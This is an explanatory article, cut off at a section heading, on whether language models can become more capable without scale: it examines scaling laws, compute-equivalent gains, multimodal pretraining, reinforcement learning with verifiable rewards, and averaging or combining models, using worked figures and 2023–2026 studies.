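# Whether AI capability can grow by combining modalities, reinforcement learning and existing models rather than by size

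## What the claim says and how size is measured

A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Since about 2020, developers have made these models more capable mainly by giving the network more adjustable numbers and training it on more text with more computation. Some researchers and laboratory leaders argue that developers can also make models more capable by training them on images as well as text, letting them learn from their own attempts at tasks, or combining existing models. Scale has several measures, and one can rise while another falls, so whether these methods work "without scale" depends on which measure is used.

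### Parameters, tokens and training compute

Parameters are the numbers in a network that training adjusts, and their number is usually written N. A token is a unit of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one, and D is the number of tokens a model trains on. Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

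A simple rule connects the three. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, obtained it by counting operations. When a network processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs about 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again. That makes 6N operations per token, and over the whole training set:

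C ≈ 6ND

The count leaves out some operations that grow with the length of the input, but these are a small share of the total for the models that Kaplan and colleagues studied. DeepMind's Chinchilla, for example, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A trained model runs only the forward pass, which takes about 2N operations for each token it reads or writes. A large N therefore makes both training and every later use of the model more expensive.

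### Scaling laws

Researchers measure how well a language model predicts text by its loss, which is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A lower loss means better prediction. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss falls as a power of size. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. When they split compute optimally between model size and training length, loss fell roughly as C^(−0.05), where C is compute, so ten times the compute lowers loss by about 11%. Such a relation is called a scaling law, and it appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

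That first formula would let loss fall all the way to zero, which cannot happen, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla, fits a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training set became. The rest is reducible loss, part of it due to too few parameters and part to too few tokens. For a fixed compute budget C ≈ 6ND, reducing one part increases the other. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best ratio of tokens to parameters, which varies as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). Since α and β are almost equal in practice, the exponent is close to zero and the best ratio stays close to 20 tokens per parameter as the budget changes. Parameters and tokens should then both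 grow as the square root of compute, and the reducible loss falls as C^(−α/2). With α = β ≈ 0.35, the value in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), that is about C^(−0.18).

The ratio of 20 only minimizes loss for a given training budget. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, developers often train small models on far more text than this ratio implies, because small models are cheap to run. A model with 7 billion parameters and 14 trillion training tokens would have taken as much compute to train as Chinchilla, with a tenth of the parameters. A small model may thus have had a very large training run, which its parameter count alone does not show.

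*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models, valid over the range where someone has measured them. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict the loss of larger ones. The predictions were poor, and they got worse as the gap in compute widened. Loss also measures how well a model predicts text, and a given drop in it can mean a large improvement or very little in solving mathematics problems or writing software.

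### The three routes and the argument about them

The first route is to add modalities, which are types of input or output other than text. A developer might train one network on both captioned photographs and articles, hoping that what it learns from each helps with the other. The second route is reinforcement learning. A language model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, are trained this way. The third route is to join existing models. In the simplest case, one model writes a program and another checks it for mistakes, but engineers can also connect or average the networks themselves. The routes can be combined, and an early example is DeepMind's Gato of 2022, a single network for text, images, games and robot control.

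In April 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, presented the general idea at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, quotes him as saying that the era of giant models was ending and that developers would make models "better in other ways". Altman cared more about capability than parameter count, and was happy to get it from fewer parameters or from several smaller models working together. Meyer also notes that cost was a likely motive, since training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million. According to The Decoder's *Large language models*, Altman compared the race for parameters to chip makers' race for clock speed in the 1990s and 2000s, and allowed that parameter counts might still grow. His remarks were about parameter count (N), and he did not promise that OpenAI would use less compute.

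The standard text for the opposing view is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). It concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the long run, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Sutton's cases are chess (where deep search beat the world champion in 1997), Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers built human knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while, but methods that relied on more computation eventually did better.

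Altman and Sutton disagree less than the two slogans suggest. Sutton objects to hand-built knowledge, not to small models as such. He names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computation grows. Reinforcement learning is a form of learning, and generating many answers and picking one is a form of search, so his argument gives reason to expect gains from both, as long as developers keep adding compute. It gives less reason to expect gains from a system whose designer decides by hand which specialist model does what.

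Parameter counts and training budgets have both grown since then, although parameter counts dipped first. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that OpenAI's GPT-4o has about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, roughly a tenth of GPT-4's count. The Decoder reports that one cause was the Chinchilla result, which led companies to train smaller models on more text. By 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants*. Training compute shows no such dip in its long-run trend. For frontier language models, it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest run in its list, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some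 850 times the figure for Chinchilla.

### Four readings of "without scale"

A claim that a system improved without scale can mean that it has the same number of parameters as before, that its training used the same total compute, that it uses the same compute for each answer, or that the total is unchanged even counting every other model that contributed. These measures can lead to very different conclusions about the same system.

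Suppose a laboratory has a model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens, which answers a mathematics question in 500 tokens. To improve it, the laboratory uses a model ten times larger, trained on 2 trillion tokens, to write worked solutions. It trains the small model on these solutions and then applies reinforcement learning, and the two steps together add 5% to the small model's training compute. For each question, the small model now writes 20 attempts of 1,500 tokens each and submits the most common final answer. Its score on a mathematics test rises a great deal.

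| What should stay the same | Original model | Improved system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 10 billion | 1 |
| Total training compute | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 1.26 × 10²² FLOP | 1.05 |
| Compute per answer | 10¹³ FLOP | 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 60 |
| Training compute of every model involved | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about 100 |

The laboratory could truthfully announce a much better model of exactly the same size and say, with a slight qualification, that training took hardly more compute. But each answer now takes more compute, as much as a 500-token answer from a model with 600 billion parameters. The improvement also depended on a larger model that took a hundred times as much compute to train as the small one.

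Which measure of size matters depends on who is asking. Someone who wants to run a model on a laptop needs to know the parameter count, while a company that sells answers by the million cares about the compute used for each answer. A laboratory that can cheaply rent an existing larger model can reasonably leave that model's training out of its budget, but anyone asking whether AI capability can grow without very large training runs anywhere should count it.

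### Compute-equivalent gain

Gains on different tests are hard to compare. Ten points on a mathematics benchmark and ten points on a reading test may represent quite different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed to convert them all into training compute. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, takes four steps:

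1. Train a model in the best way with compute C and measure its performance, p.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model with the same training compute plus the new method.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the method would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.2), close to the exponent of 0.18 above, a new method that cuts that loss by 10% has the same effect as training with about 1.7 times the compute. To get the same cut without the method, the developer would need (C′/C)^(−0.2) = 0.9, so C′/C = (1/0.9)⁵ ≈ 1.7. A method that halved the reducible loss would have the same effect as training with 2⁵ = 32 times the compute.

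The answer depends heavily on the exponent. If loss fell only as C^(−0.05), the same 10% cut would take (1/0.9)²⁰, or about 8, times as much compute. The method would be no better, but extra compute would reduce loss more slowly. Davidson and colleagues say that a high gain in their own figures may likewise indicate a benchmark on which more training compute does little.

Their paper, from December 2023, surveys what they call post-training enhancements, which developers apply after the main training run. These include tools such as a web browser, better prompts, programs that coordinate several calls to a model, ways of choosing among candidate answers, and better data for further training. The survey covers reinforcement learning mainly in the form common at the time, in which a model learns from human preferences, and includes no case of adding images. Most of the enhancements gave a gain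 above 5, and some above 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original run, but about 10% for one model further trained on mathematical and scientific text. A popular summary, Epoch AI's *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), describes the result as "5 to 20x" more compute at under 1% of the cost.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. For most estimates, they searched published results for cases where a smaller model with the enhancement outscored a larger one without it, and took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain. For instance, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with access to tools including a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, which implied a gain of more than 20 times. It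 showed no significant improvement on translation, even though it could use a translation system. The method is also biased towards high estimates, because the survey generally kept the largest gain for each benchmark and the original researchers had reasons to pick benchmarks that suited their enhancements.

One of their rechecks gives an idea of how large the error could be. They first estimated that chain-of-thought prompting, where the user gets the model to reason step by step, produced a gain of about 9 on mathematics benchmarks. That figure came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was easy to match because it had trained on too little text for its size. With data from a different family of models, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven benchmarks, most of them less mathematical. An eighth benchmark gave no usable figure because the larger model scored below the smaller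 one.

The measure also excludes the compute needed to run a model, so the survey lists it separately. In one experiment, a model of 6 billion parameters generated 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second network, trained to judge them, chose the best. This method outperformed a model of 175 billion parameters, a gain of more than 26 for about 0.05% extra training. However, it used 200 times as much compute per answer as the small model alone, while the larger model used only about 29 times as much. The small system therefore needed roughly seven times more compute per answer than the larger model. Orca, a model of 13 billion parameters, came close to ChatGPT with no extra compute per answer by training on explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues observe that this technique cannot improve the largest models, since it requires a better model to learn from.

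These results come from the generation of GPT-3 and PaLM and are best read as rough orders of magnitude on favourable tasks. They do show that an addition requiring little compute can sometimes improve a model as much as a much larger training run would. They also show that the compute saved may be spent instead on running the model, or may already have been spent by someone else on training. The first question about any later result on images, reinforcement learning or joined models is therefore what the experimenters held fixed.

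## Theory of what each kind of combination can add

Theory gives reasons to expect gains from all three kinds of combination and sets limits on those gains. Images can contain information that text lacks, reinforcement learning can turn rare successes into common ones, and combined models can cancel some of each other's errors. How much each adds depends on a few quantities, such as how often a model already succeeds or how similar two models' mistakes are.

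### Images and text as two views of one world

A photograph of a car shows the shape of its headlights but not its year of manufacture, which a written description may give. Images and text about the same object depend on the same facts, so each can narrow down what the other leaves uncertain. This could work even if nobody has matched photographs with descriptions, because a model that sees many cars and reads many articles about cars learns about the same things from both.

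Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, prove a version of this argument for a simplified world. Some facts, θ_c, affect both images and text, while others affect only images (θ_x) or only text (θ_y). Each image X and each text Y is a weighted sum of the relevant facts plus random noise:

X = A_c θ_c + A_x θ_x + noise

Y = B_c θ_c + B_y θ_y + noise

The proof uses Fisher information, I, which measures how tightly data pin down an unknown quantity. In the simplest case, the best estimate of that quantity has a variance of 1/I. When the images and texts are independent samples, their information about the shared facts adds up:

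I_joint = I_images + I_text

Any text with information about a shared fact therefore makes the estimate of that fact more precise, even if the texts are not matched to images.

Suppose a collection of photographs provides 100 units of information about the size of objects but only 1 about their weight, and a collection of texts provides 10 units about each. Adding the texts cuts the variance of the size estimate by only 9%, from 1/100 to 1/110, but cuts the variance of the weight estimate by 91%, from 1 to 1/11. Doubling the photographs instead would halve both variances. One more text can therefore help more than one more photograph, even when the goal is only to model photographs, if the text covers something that photographs rarely show. Gupta and colleagues also prove this and confirm it on artificial data of the same linear form.

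In this theory extra data can never do harm, but in real training it can, because a network has a limited number of parameters and compute used on images is not available for text. The theory also assumes that the matrices A and B are known, whereas a network has to learn which pixels and words concern the same fact. Finally, it accounts for the number of samples but not the compute needed to process them.

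*Better Together* trained one shared network on images and text, with no information about which image belonged to which text. After training, the researchers dropped the text part and tested the network on images alone. Average accuracy on nine image-classification datasets rose from 81.5% to 84.0% when they retrained the whole image model. The largest gain was on car models, from 79.5% to 86.4%, while accuracy fell slightly on one dataset. In a separate test with few labelled images, the average gain was 5.8 points with one image per class, 4.5 with two and 2.7 with four. One would expect this if information from text and images adds up, since text matters most where images are scarce. Text on unrelated subjects brought no improvement.

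However, the "unpaired" texts were not fully independent of the images. In these classification experiments, the researchers generated texts about the classes the model had to recognize, turned them into numbers with a frozen 3-billion-parameter language model, and used the average for each class to set the classifier's starting weights. The final image classifier was no larger than before, but it benefited from a much larger text model that someone else had trained.

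The mathematics is symmetrical, so in theory images can also help a language model. Gupta and colleagues did not test this, and they say it remains to be shown whether images or sound can help with text tasks. This direction matters most for the claim that language models can improve by learning from images.

### Whether text already contains what images would add

A language model trained on trillions of tokens may already have learned most of what text and images have in common. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives one reason to think so. It proposes that as networks grow and train on more varied data, they converge on the same representation of the world, whether they learn from images or text. A representation here is the list of numbers that a network produces for each input, and two networks have similar representations if they place the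 same inputs close together.

To test this, Huh and colleagues took captioned images from Wikipedia and gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models. For each item, they listed the ten others that each model placed nearest to it, then counted how many the vision and language models had in common. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, although no language model had been trained on images. The best score was about 0.16, which means that fewer than two in ten neighbours matched. Their mathematical argument for full convergence assumes that each kind of data preserves all the information about the underlying events. They acknowledge that this is not true of real images and sentences, noting that a picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech".

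People have drawn opposite conclusions from the hypothesis. Some take it to mean that language is enough, since every kind of data leads to the same place and text is the most convenient. Huh and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants the best language model should also train it on images, because both kinds of data help to find the shared representation. They suggest that the main benefit of data linking the two may be that a model needs fewer samples. (Phillip Isola of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is an author of both this paper and *Better Together*.)

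Both conclusions can be partly right because information from different sources adds up. If text provides 1,000 units of information about some shared fact and images provide 10, adding images reduces the variance by about 1%. If text provides only 1 unit, adding the same images reduces it by 91%. Images should therefore add little on subjects people write about constantly, and more on those they seldom describe, such as how objects fit together in space. Images should also help a model with little text to learn from more than one with a lot.

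Later work suggests that text and image models share less than the original measurements implied. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks' representations are unrelated. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs of images and captions to measure the score expected by chance. After the correction, most of the evidence for convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the agreement about which items are near neighbours remained.

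*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) then examined that remaining agreement. The original test had only 1,024 items, so the ten nearest neighbours of a car might just be the other vehicles. With 15 million items, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. For one pair of models, the overlap in neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept an overlap of 0.35 or more in collections of that size. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words.

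Text models thus seem to recover broad categories but not the finer structure that vision models capture within them. This weakens the argument that text makes images redundant, but it does not show that images improve performance on text, since visual details such as a car's pose do not help with tasks like algebra.

### Why reinforcement learning needs some initial success

When a program checks the model's answers, researchers speak of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They often describe what a model can do before and after this training by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

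pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k score is the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem, averaged over all the problems. It can separate models that score the same on a single attempt. If one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves one half of the problems and never the other, both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten independent attempts per problem, the first model scores 99.9% and the second still scores 50%.

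In a common form of RLVR, the model writes 16 attempts at a problem and a program scores each attempt 1 or 0. The algorithm subtracts the average from each score, then adjusts the parameters to make attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If four attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

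If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts (p = 0.001), the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.999^16, or 1.6%. With 64 attempts it is 6.2%, and it takes 693 attempts to reach 50%. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, reaching 50% takes about 693,000. Returning to the problem several times during training helps only in proportion to the number of added attempts, so ten rounds of 16 attempts give a 15% chance of ever seeing a success.

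This limit comes from sampling, not from what the network can represent. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, point out that a language model normally gives every possible answer some probability above zero, but many correct answers are so unlikely that nobody will ever see them in practice. They write the aim of training as maximizing the reward minus a penalty, of strength 1/β, for moving away from the original model. For a single problem, one can solve this exactly. The best new model multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^β:

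p′/(1 − p′) = e^β × p/(1 − p)

If e^β is 1,000, p rises from 0.001 to about 0.5 on one problem, but from 0.000001 to only 0.001 on a harder one. Training could achieve this if it had access to every possible answer, but in practice it has only the answers that the model happens to produce.

A few successes may not be enough for reinforcement learning to work either. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) constructs a task in which one choice always leads to the reward, but consistently making the opposite choice leads to it half the time. A model that starts out poor at the task can settle on the wrong choice and stay there. In experiments with real models, Chen, He and Zhao (*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, 2026) found that many hard problems remained unsolved after training even though the model had produced correct attempts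 at them. They attribute this to flaws in how the model represents those problems, which further reinforcement learning did little to repair.

### Partial credit, easier problems and combined skills

When a model has too few successes to learn from, one option is to reward progress. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish rewards for the final outcome, for each step of the reasoning and for each token. With a reward for each step, a model can get credit for the sound first half of a failed solution. But something has to judge which steps are good, and this can bring back the original difficulty.

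In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters a puzzle with ten paths leading out from a centre, each ten points long. The model received a list of the connections and had to find the path to a given end point. It never succeeded at first, and ordinary reinforcement learning had no effect. Two methods that reward intermediate steps also failed, as did one that encourages varied attempts. The step-based methods judge a step by continuing from it several times and counting how often the result is correct, so when no continuation succeeds, they give no credit to any step. They still failed when the continuations came from a separate model that could already solve many of the puzzles. Partial credit is more promising when the checker can calculate it directly from the answer, for example when a program passes three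 of its ten tests.

Adding easier problems did work. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in an equal number of puzzles with five paths of five points, the same algorithm learned to solve the hard ones. From other easy puzzles, the model learned habits that didn't help with the hard ones. With only two paths, it learned to try two and stop, and with paths of only two points, it learned to look up the answer without searching. Prakash and Buvanesh used a single small model and one kind of puzzle, so the experiment shows that the barrier can be overcome but not how often this will happen in mathematics or programming.

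Training on easier problems can help because hard tasks often combine several skills. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, independently. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.5^10, or about 0.001. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, that chance rises to 0.9^10, or about 35%, and 16 attempts almost always include a correct one. The model can then solve problems it almost never solved before, without learning any new individual skill. In the puzzle experiment, a model trained only on the five-path version solved about 65% of the ten-path puzzles.

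Whether training leads to new abilities therefore depends partly on which problems developers choose and how well they increase the difficulty. It also depends on the base model (the model before reinforcement learning), which must already have the component skills to some degree. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs (2025)* found that base models solved more problems than their trained versions when both could make many attempts, so the training it examined mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

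### How much information a reward contains

Reinforcement learning also gives a model little information for the compute it uses, as Toby Ord of Oxford University argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). During pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, it finds out the correct next token at every position. Ord estimates that this provides about 3 bits of new information per token for most of the training. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens and then find out only whether the answer was right. That provides at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token, which is about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For a task that takes a million tokens, the difference is about 3 million times.

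An attempt provides the full bit only when the model succeeds half the time, because the result is then hardest to predict. At a success rate of one in a thousand, the average attempt provides about 0.011 bits. Problems that the model almost always or almost never solves therefore contribute little, which is another reason to choose problems of intermediate difficulty.

Ord notes that these figures are upper limits, so a model may learn less from either kind of training, and that partial scores could provide more than one bit. Information also varies in value, and knowing that a method of solving problems works may be far more useful than knowing the exact wording of a careless internet comment. Ord guesses that reinforcement learning produces great skill in the tasks developers train on, but less of the broad, unplanned improvement that came from pretraining on more text.

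It is tempting to conclude that the benefits of reinforcement learning must also grow more slowly as developers add compute, but a constant inefficiency does not have this effect. Suppose performance under pretraining is a + b log C, where C is compute and the logarithm is to base 10. If reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times the compute for the same result, its performance is

a + b log(C/10,000) = (a − 4b) + b log C

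The curve moves to the right but has the same slope, so each tenfold increase in compute still adds b.

The slope changes only if the inefficiency grows during training. Ord expects it to grow because laboratories are training models on increasingly long tasks. If the length of answers increases in proportion to the number of answers so far, total compute grows as the square of that number. A hundred times the compute then produces only ten times as many answers. If performance depends on the logarithm of the number of answers, this would halve the slope. If answers stayed the same length, the slope would not flatten for this reason.

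### Averaging the predictions of several models

Joining models can help because they make different mistakes. Take k models that each estimate some number, with errors that average zero and have a variance of σ². Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two models. The average of their estimates has an error variance of

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

The formula splits each model's error into a part that the models share and a part that is independent. Independent errors tend to cancel when averaged, so they contribute less as k grows, but averaging does not reduce the shared part. With a correlation of 0.6, averaging five models leaves 68% of the variance of a single model, and adding more models can never bring it below 60%.

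| Correlation of errors | Variance left with 2 models | 5 models | 20 models | No limit on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 44% | 34% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68% | 62% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 92% | 91% | 90% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few models, while the compute needed to run the models rises in proportion to their number. The typical size of an error is the square root of the variance, so it falls by less than the variance shown in the table. With five models and a correlation of 0.6, it falls by only 18%.

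Choosing among answers is different because one correct answer is enough if a reliable checker can recognize it. With such a checker, two models that each solve 60% of problems would together solve 60% if they fail on the same problems, 84% if their failures are independent, and 100% if they never fail on the same problem. Without a checker, voting can still select a wrong answer with high confidence when most of the models make the same mistake.

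If strong models become more alike, averaging them may bring less benefit. Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision models, the more capable ones had more similar representations. Similar representations do not necessarily mean the same errors, but models trained on much the same data will probably share many of them. But similarity also makes it easier to connect networks directly. Huh and colleagues cite work that connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear layer. Such a connection gives the language model a new type of input, so its value, unlike that of averaging, does not depend on cancelling errors.

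### When it is possible to average the weights

Developers can also combine several models with the same architecture into one model of the same size by averaging their parameters, or weights. Running the combined model takes less computation than running each model separately, but averaging usually fails for networks trained from different random starting points. Different arrangements of weights can compute the same thing, and the average of two arrangements may compute something else.

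A network with two internal units illustrates the problem. Each unit multiplies the input by a weight, replaces any negative result with zero and multiplies by a second weight. The network then adds the two results. If one unit's weights are both +1 and the other's are both −1, the output always equals the input. For an input of 3, the units contribute 3 and 0, and for −3, they contribute 0 and −3. A second network with the same two units in the opposite order gives identical outputs. But averaging the two networks position by position combines +1 with −1 everywhere, so every weight and every output becomes zero. A layer with n units has n! possible orders, and nothing makes two separately trained networks arrive at the same one.

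Copies of the same pretrained model start with their units in the same order, and moderate further training usually keeps the copies close enough for each unit to keep its role. Two networks with weights θ_A and θ_B are linearly mode connected if the loss does not rise noticeably above that of the two networks anywhere on the straight line between their weights, (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B for t between 0 and 1. The average is the point where t = ½. Networks with different starting points sometimes have this property once the units of one are reordered to match those of the other, and Huh and colleagues cite evidence of this.

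Linear mode connectivity means that averaging two networks' weights does little harm, but it does not guarantee an improvement. If the loss is bowl-shaped around the two networks, the loss of their average is at most the mean of their two losses, so the average can still be worse than the better network. When the networks differ only slightly, averaging their weights has nearly the same effect as averaging their outputs, so the formula for correlated errors applies approximately. Models with a common origin may be close enough to average safely, but they are likely to share many errors, which limits the gain because fewer independent errors are left to cancel.

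### The sizes that theory leaves open

These arguments show that gains are possible but limited, and the size of the gains depends on quantities that only experiments can measure. Averaging two models removes 35% of the error variance if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, but only 5% if it is 0.9. Depending on the model's success rate on a problem, a batch of 16 attempts may be almost certain to include a success or almost certain not to. The value of images for a language model depends on how much the text has left out, which nobody knows in advance.

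The theories also measure resources in different units. Fisher information counts samples, pass@k counts attempts and the formula for averaging counts models, so none of them gives a compute-equivalent gain. To find out whether images improve a language model more than the same compute used for additional text, researchers have to train both versions and compare them.

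## Controlled pretraining experiments with images and text

In 2026, four studies trained language models on both text and images and compared them with models trained without the images. Adding images could have three effects. The model could learn to handle a new kind of input, for example by answering questions about a photograph. It could keep its ability with text, even though what it learns about images takes up some of the same parameters. Or it could get better at text-only tasks. Each effect needs separate evidence, and only better results on text would show that images improve a language model at what it already does.

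### Why the experiments start from scratch

Most models that accept images began as finished language models. Developers connect a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into lists of numbers, to the language model through a small trained layer, then continue training on images with text. If the resulting model can find its way through a maze described in words, it may have learned this from images or may have had the ability already. Comparing it with the original language model does not show which, because the further training also added captions and other text. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) give this difficulty as their reason for training from scratch in *Beyond Language Modeling*, a study from Meta and New York University.

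A native multimodal model, which learns from text and images in one network from the start, avoids most of this problem, though it can still inherit some knowledge on the image side. By default, Tong and colleagues used SigLIP 2, a vision encoder already trained on images and their captions. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a later study from Meta and the University of Oxford, did the same. Both studies' image results therefore depend partly on that earlier training, but their models' language abilities do not come from an earlier language model.

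### The padding experiment

Adding captioned images to the training data gives a model more text as well as images. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the two. At each of six sizes, they trained a pair of models on the same examples in the same order. One model received the images, while the other received the same blank token in place of every image token. Both models read the same text and processed the same number of tokens, so training took the same compute. Both were trained to predict only text. The models had no pretrained vision encoder, only a single layer that learned to convert image patches into tokens.

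The models were mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks of parameters and use only some of them for each token (here 8 of 128). They ranged from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, meaning the parameters used for each token. Each model trained on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text and 75 billion multimodal tokens, which included images and their accompanying text.

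Training on images made almost no difference to loss on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of models with equal size and compute, and found that the loss without images ranged from 0.095% lower to 0.128% higher than with images, averaging 0.006% lower. When they fitted a scaling law to each set of models, the reducible loss fell with the same exponent, 0.198, and the irreducible loss was 1.829 with images and 1.831 without. The best division of compute between parameters and tokens was also nearly the same.

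Twins also scored similarly on text benchmarks. Their average scores across 15 benchmarks, which covered knowledge, mathematics, programming and common sense, never differed by more than 0.8 points. Differences on individual benchmarks were larger. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained with images scored 4.3 points higher than its twin on questions about social situations and 4.2 points lower on a collection of hard reasoning puzzles. Each model was trained only once, so differences of this size on one benchmark may be due to chance.

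The images did help with text that came with a picture. Without them, the loss on this text was 3.35% higher at the smallest compute budget and 8.09% higher at the largest, which was about 24 times as big. The fitted relation is

gap ∝ C^0.256

where C is the compute spent on the image-text data, so ten times the compute makes the gap about 1.8 times as large. One would expect this if models get better at interpreting images as they grow and train for longer, since a caption is easier to predict for a model that can make out the picture. The growing gap therefore measures a new input ability, and says nothing about text that has no picture.

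### Spatial reasoning from text alone

The best evidence that images can improve text ability comes from spatial tasks. Wu and colleagues tested the same models on 15 benchmarks that describe places and objects entirely in words. In some, the model has to follow a route through a grid, and in another it has to list the moves that stack blocks into a given tower. The table compares the results with those on the general text benchmarks, in percentage points.

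| Active parameters | General text: advantage with images | Spatial score with images | Spatial score with padding | Spatial advantage with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | −0.01 | 15.41 | 15.10 | +0.31 |
| 128 million | +0.09 | 24.28 | 20.66 | +3.62 |
| 340 million | +0.78 | 25.01 | 25.03 | −0.02 |
| 590 million | −0.36 | 28.13 | 26.97 | +1.16 |
| 874 million | +0.32 | 30.27 | 29.05 | +1.22 |
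| 3 billion | +0.58 | 44.25 | 39.87 | +4.38 |

Increasing the model's size raised scores much more than adding images did. Between 874 million and 3 billion parameters, the padding model gained 10.8 points for about 3.4 times the compute. At that rate, matching the 4.4 points that images added would take roughly 1.6 times the compute, which is a crude estimate of the images' compute-equivalent gain on these tests. On general text, that factor was close to 1, meaning images gave essentially no benefit.

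The benefit also depended on the task. Over the training of the largest model, images added an average of 2.9 points on localization (identifying or counting objects by their described positions), 3.0 on navigation and 5.2 on planning with blocks. On spatial relations, geometry and physical common sense, the average difference was at most 0.6 points either way. Wu and colleagues do not claim to have found the mechanism, but they suggest that images help a model track an arrangement as it changes, and that a model can solve many of the other problems with rules or facts learned from text.

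The researchers tested the 3-billion-parameter models 13 times during training. The model with images led by 4.4 points at the end, but its average lead was only about 1.9 points, and it was slightly behind in three of the tests. Between the last two tests, the padding model's score on the block task jumped from 5.9% to 21.0%, which cut the gap on that task from 16 points to 6.6. Comparing the models at a single stage of training can therefore be misleading.

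On the block task, the larger model with images seems to have been better than its twin at planning the whole tower but worse at checking each move. On towers of 5 to 12 blocks, it succeeded in 16.6% of attempts and the twin in 13.0%. Over the whole task, the twin more often wrote a series of legal moves that failed to produce the tower (1,121 attempts against 523), and most of these plans were too short to have worked. The model with images more often made an illegal move (882 attempts against 427), often by trying to pick up a block that had another on top of it.

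The models also sometimes reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. Wu and colleagues read each of the 12 models' first responses to eight problems. Of the 27 answers that the tests accepted, nine came from reasoning with serious errors. In one case, the largest model with images replaced a move down with a move right and lost track of the objects along the route, but still named the correct destination.

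### What the images cost in compute

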